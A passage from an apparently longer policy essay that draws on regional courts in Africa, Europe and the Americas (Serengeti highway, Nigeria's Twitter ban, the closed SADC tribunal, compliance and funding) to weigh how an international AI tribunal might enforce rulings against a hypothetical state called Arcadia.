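The African Network for Animal Welfare, a Kenyan charity, sued Tanzania in 2010 over a planned highway through the north of Serengeti National Park. Scientists feared that traffic would disrupt the annual wildebeest migration. In June 2014 the East African Court of Justice ruled that a paved road across the park would breach the East African Community's treaty, and prohibited Tanzania from building one. The Court left the government free to pursue other plans that would not damage the park.

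This order was stronger than the one the Turkish residents received, but Tanzania had less reason to resist it. The government had already told UNESCO's World Heritage Committee in 2011, under pressure from conservationists and foreign donors, that the stretch inside the park would stay unpaved. The case shows that the Court will prohibit a project, but it is weak evidence that a government would give up a project it still wanted.

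In November 2020, four civil society groups sued in the East African Court of Justice over the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, which is to carry Ugandan oil about 1,440 kilometres to the Tanzanian coast. They argued that the two governments had approved it without proper consultation or environmental and human rights assessments. The Court dismissed the case in November 2023 without ruling on those arguments, because the groups had sued too late. Under the East African Community treaty, private parties must sue within two months of a decision or of learning about it, and the judges held that the groups could have sued over an agreement the governments signed in 2017. The appeal judges upheld the dismissal in November 2025.

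The time limit came from an earlier dispute. In November 2006 the Court stopped Kenya's nominees from taking their seats in the regional assembly because Kenya had not elected them as the treaty required. Within months the member governments amended the treaty to add the two-month limit, an appeals division and new grounds for removing judges. The appeals division is a reasonable safeguard, but the time limit mainly protects governments, especially where they negotiate projects in secret. If an AI treaty had a similar time limit, the period should start when the government publishes the licence and the test results.

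In West Africa, the dispute was over a government's attempt to block access to a technology. Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and officials threatened to prosecute people who kept using it. The Nigerian organisation SERAP and others sued in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). On 22 June the court ordered Nigeria not to punish anyone for using Twitter while the case was pending.

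The suspension continued until January 2022, when the government said Twitter had agreed to open an office in Nigeria and pay tax there. In July 2022, the Court ruled that the suspension had been unlawful and ordered Nigeria not to repeat it. The interim order came within three weeks and may have protected users, but the final judgment came six months after the suspension had ended.

The Twitter case also shows that a regional human rights court's ruling could conflict with an AI body's decision. The Court held that the suspension had no basis in law and violated freedom of expression. If Arcadia blocked a public chatbot because an international body objected, users could argue the same about the block. Arcadia would have a stronger defence if a published statute authorised the block and the evidence showed a serious danger.

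### The tribunal that governments closed

Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, challenged the seizure of his farm before the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). Zimbabwe had changed its constitution in 2005 so that farmers could not contest such seizures in its own courts. Dozens of other farmers joined the case. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied them access to justice and discriminated against them by race. It ordered the government to leave the remaining farmers on their land and to compensate three it had already evicted.

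Zimbabwe refused to comply with the judgment, and its High Court declined to register it. The tribunal reported the refusal to the region's heads of government, who could have penalised Zimbabwe. Instead, in August 2010, they left vacancies on the bench unfilled and ordered a review of the tribunal's powers. These decisions stopped the tribunal's work, and the heads of government extended the suspension in 2011. In 2014 they signed a protocol for a new tribunal that would hear only disputes between states, so a farmer like Campbell could not bring a case to it.

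South African courts enforced the tribunal's order that Zimbabwe pay some of the farmers' legal costs. A high court registered the order, and the farmers had a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean government seized to pay it. In *Government of Zimbabwe v Fick* (2013), South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld the registration. It extended the common-law rule on enforcing foreign judgments to cover an international tribunal whose authority South Africa had accepted. The house was sold at auction in 2015.

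The South African judges could order the sale of a house in Cape Town, but they had no power to return a farm in Zimbabwe. Investors face the same limit when they enforce an arbitration award abroad. In 2018 the Constitutional Court also ruled that South Africa's president had acted unlawfully when he helped to suspend the tribunal and signed the 2014 protocol, but by then the tribunal had not heard a case for eight years.

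### Private access and national allies

In 1997 Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that international courts work best when private parties can sue and national institutions help carry out the judgments. Private parties bring cases that governments would not. Turkey's neighbours had no reason to sue over the mine near Bergama, and no state challenged the Twitter suspension.

Letting private people bring cases does not make governments obey a court. The ECOWAS Court is among the easiest to use of the six systems in the table, because people need not try their national courts first, yet its officials say that governments have carried out fewer than a third of its judgments. The SADC tribunal was also open to private people, and its member governments closed it after a private claim. Private access may even increase the danger to a court by bringing it politically sensitive cases before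 governments have learned to trust it.

Foreign victims may be unable to bring a case. In 2024 the European Court rejected a climate case by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over people living in Portugal. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court took the broader view that a state can be held responsible for activities on its territory that harm people abroad. Much of the potential harm from Arcadia's model would fall outside Arcadia, so the European rule would exclude many of the people with the strongest complaints.

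Support from national institutions has a better record, but it matters which institution helps. Turkish judges supported the residents of Bergama for years, but ministers evaded their rulings. Andean patent offices made the licensing decisions themselves, so once they accepted the Tribunal's rulings, nobody had to force them to comply. Alexandra Huneeus similarly found in a 2011 study of the Inter-American Court that states carried out its orders more often when the government could act alone than when judges or prosecutors also had to act. Only the government or its regulator has to act on an order to revoke a licence, so compliance should be easier if they are willing.

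National judges can also resist a regional court. The Inter-American Court expects them to disregard statutes that conflict with the American Convention, much as EU law requires of judges in member states. Courts in several Latin American countries have accepted this to varying degrees. But in 2017 Argentina's Supreme Court refused to annul one of its own judgments despite an order from the Inter-American Court. It reasoned that an international court could not act as a further court of appeal.

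### Backlash and money

In 2016, Alter, James Gathii and Helfer compared the African disputes. Kenya wanted to weaken the East African court after the 2006 ruling. The Gambia tried in 2009 to restrict the ECOWAS Court after losing cases about the disappearance and torture of journalists. Only Zimbabwe, which attacked the SADC tribunal, got what it wanted. In West Africa, the other governments rejected the Gambian proposal after consulting legal experts and civil society groups. In East Africa, lawyers and the region's officials limited the damage to the court. SADC's secretariat was weak and did little to defend the tribunal.

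That explanation fits these three courts, but the disputes also differed. Land seizures were central to the Zimbabwean government's political survival, and other southern African leaders regarded land as a colonial legacy that foreign judges should leave alone. The Gambia had little influence and was defending abuses that its neighbours had no interest in excusing. If an AI tribunal ruled against a model that a powerful government considered vital, the dispute would be closer to Zimbabwe's.

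Governments can also withdraw individuals' access to a court without closing it. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which covers much of the continent, hears direct complaints from individuals only if their state has made a special declaration. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Ivory Coast withdrew their declarations between 2016 and 2020, mostly after unwelcome rulings.

Caribbean governments protected their court's budget in advance by setting up a trust fund of US$100 million, which the Caribbean Development Bank raised, so that no member could cut off the judges' salaries after losing a case. The Inter-American Commission had no such protection when Brazil threatened to withhold its contributions, and in 2016 it nearly lost 40 per cent of its staff because it was short of money. A trust fund would be a sensible precaution for an AI tribunal, but it would not have saved the SADC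 tribunal, because the governments there stopped appointing judges.

Paying a court's judges is also easier than making states pay the compensation it orders. The Council of Europe calculated that Russia owed more than €3 billion in compensation and interest under European Court judgments at the end of 2025. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the Court can no longer hear complaints about Russia's actions since that September. Expulsion is the Council's most severe penalty, but it also takes the Court away from the people who may need it most. Azerbaijan, which is still a member, already had a large backlog of judgments against it when it stopped reporting on them in March 2025.

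Most European governments still do better. In 2025 the supervising committee closed 949 cases, including 194 leading ones, and the Council of Europe says that most members pay compensation on time. Governments therefore seem more willing to pay a fixed sum than to change a law or close a mine. Basch and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Americas.

### The United States and China

No regional court can bind either country. The United States belongs to the Organization of American States (OAS) and signed the American Convention in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the Inter-American Court cannot hear cases against it. People may still file complaints against it with the Inter-American Commission. FIDH's *The Inter-American Commission* states that countries outside the Convention are bound only by the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which was not drafted as a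 binding document. The Commission applies the Declaration to all OAS members, but the United States maintains that it creates no legal duties.

The Commission tried to use this power in March 2002, when it asked the United States to have a competent tribunal determine the legal status of the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The US government answered that the Commission had no jurisdiction. The Commission also asked for a stay of Medellín's execution, without success. A request to suspend an American AI licence would probably get the same response, although it might help opponents gain publicity or support in Congress.

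China belongs to no regional court, and Asia has no human rights court for it to join. The Council of Europe's AI convention is open to states outside Europe, and the United States signed it in 2024, but neither China nor the United States can be brought before the European Court of Human Rights through it. The convention leaves governments to settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

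Regional courts do have jurisdiction over some countries that the leading developers depend on. The European Court's jurisdiction covers the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chip-printing machines, and Britain, which hosts large AI laboratories and data centres. Residents could challenge a permit for a data centre there, for example because of its noise or pollution. The court would examine whether the authorities had assessed the effects on the people nearby. As in *Taşkın*, it could find a violation and award compensation but would leave the decision on the permit to the government.
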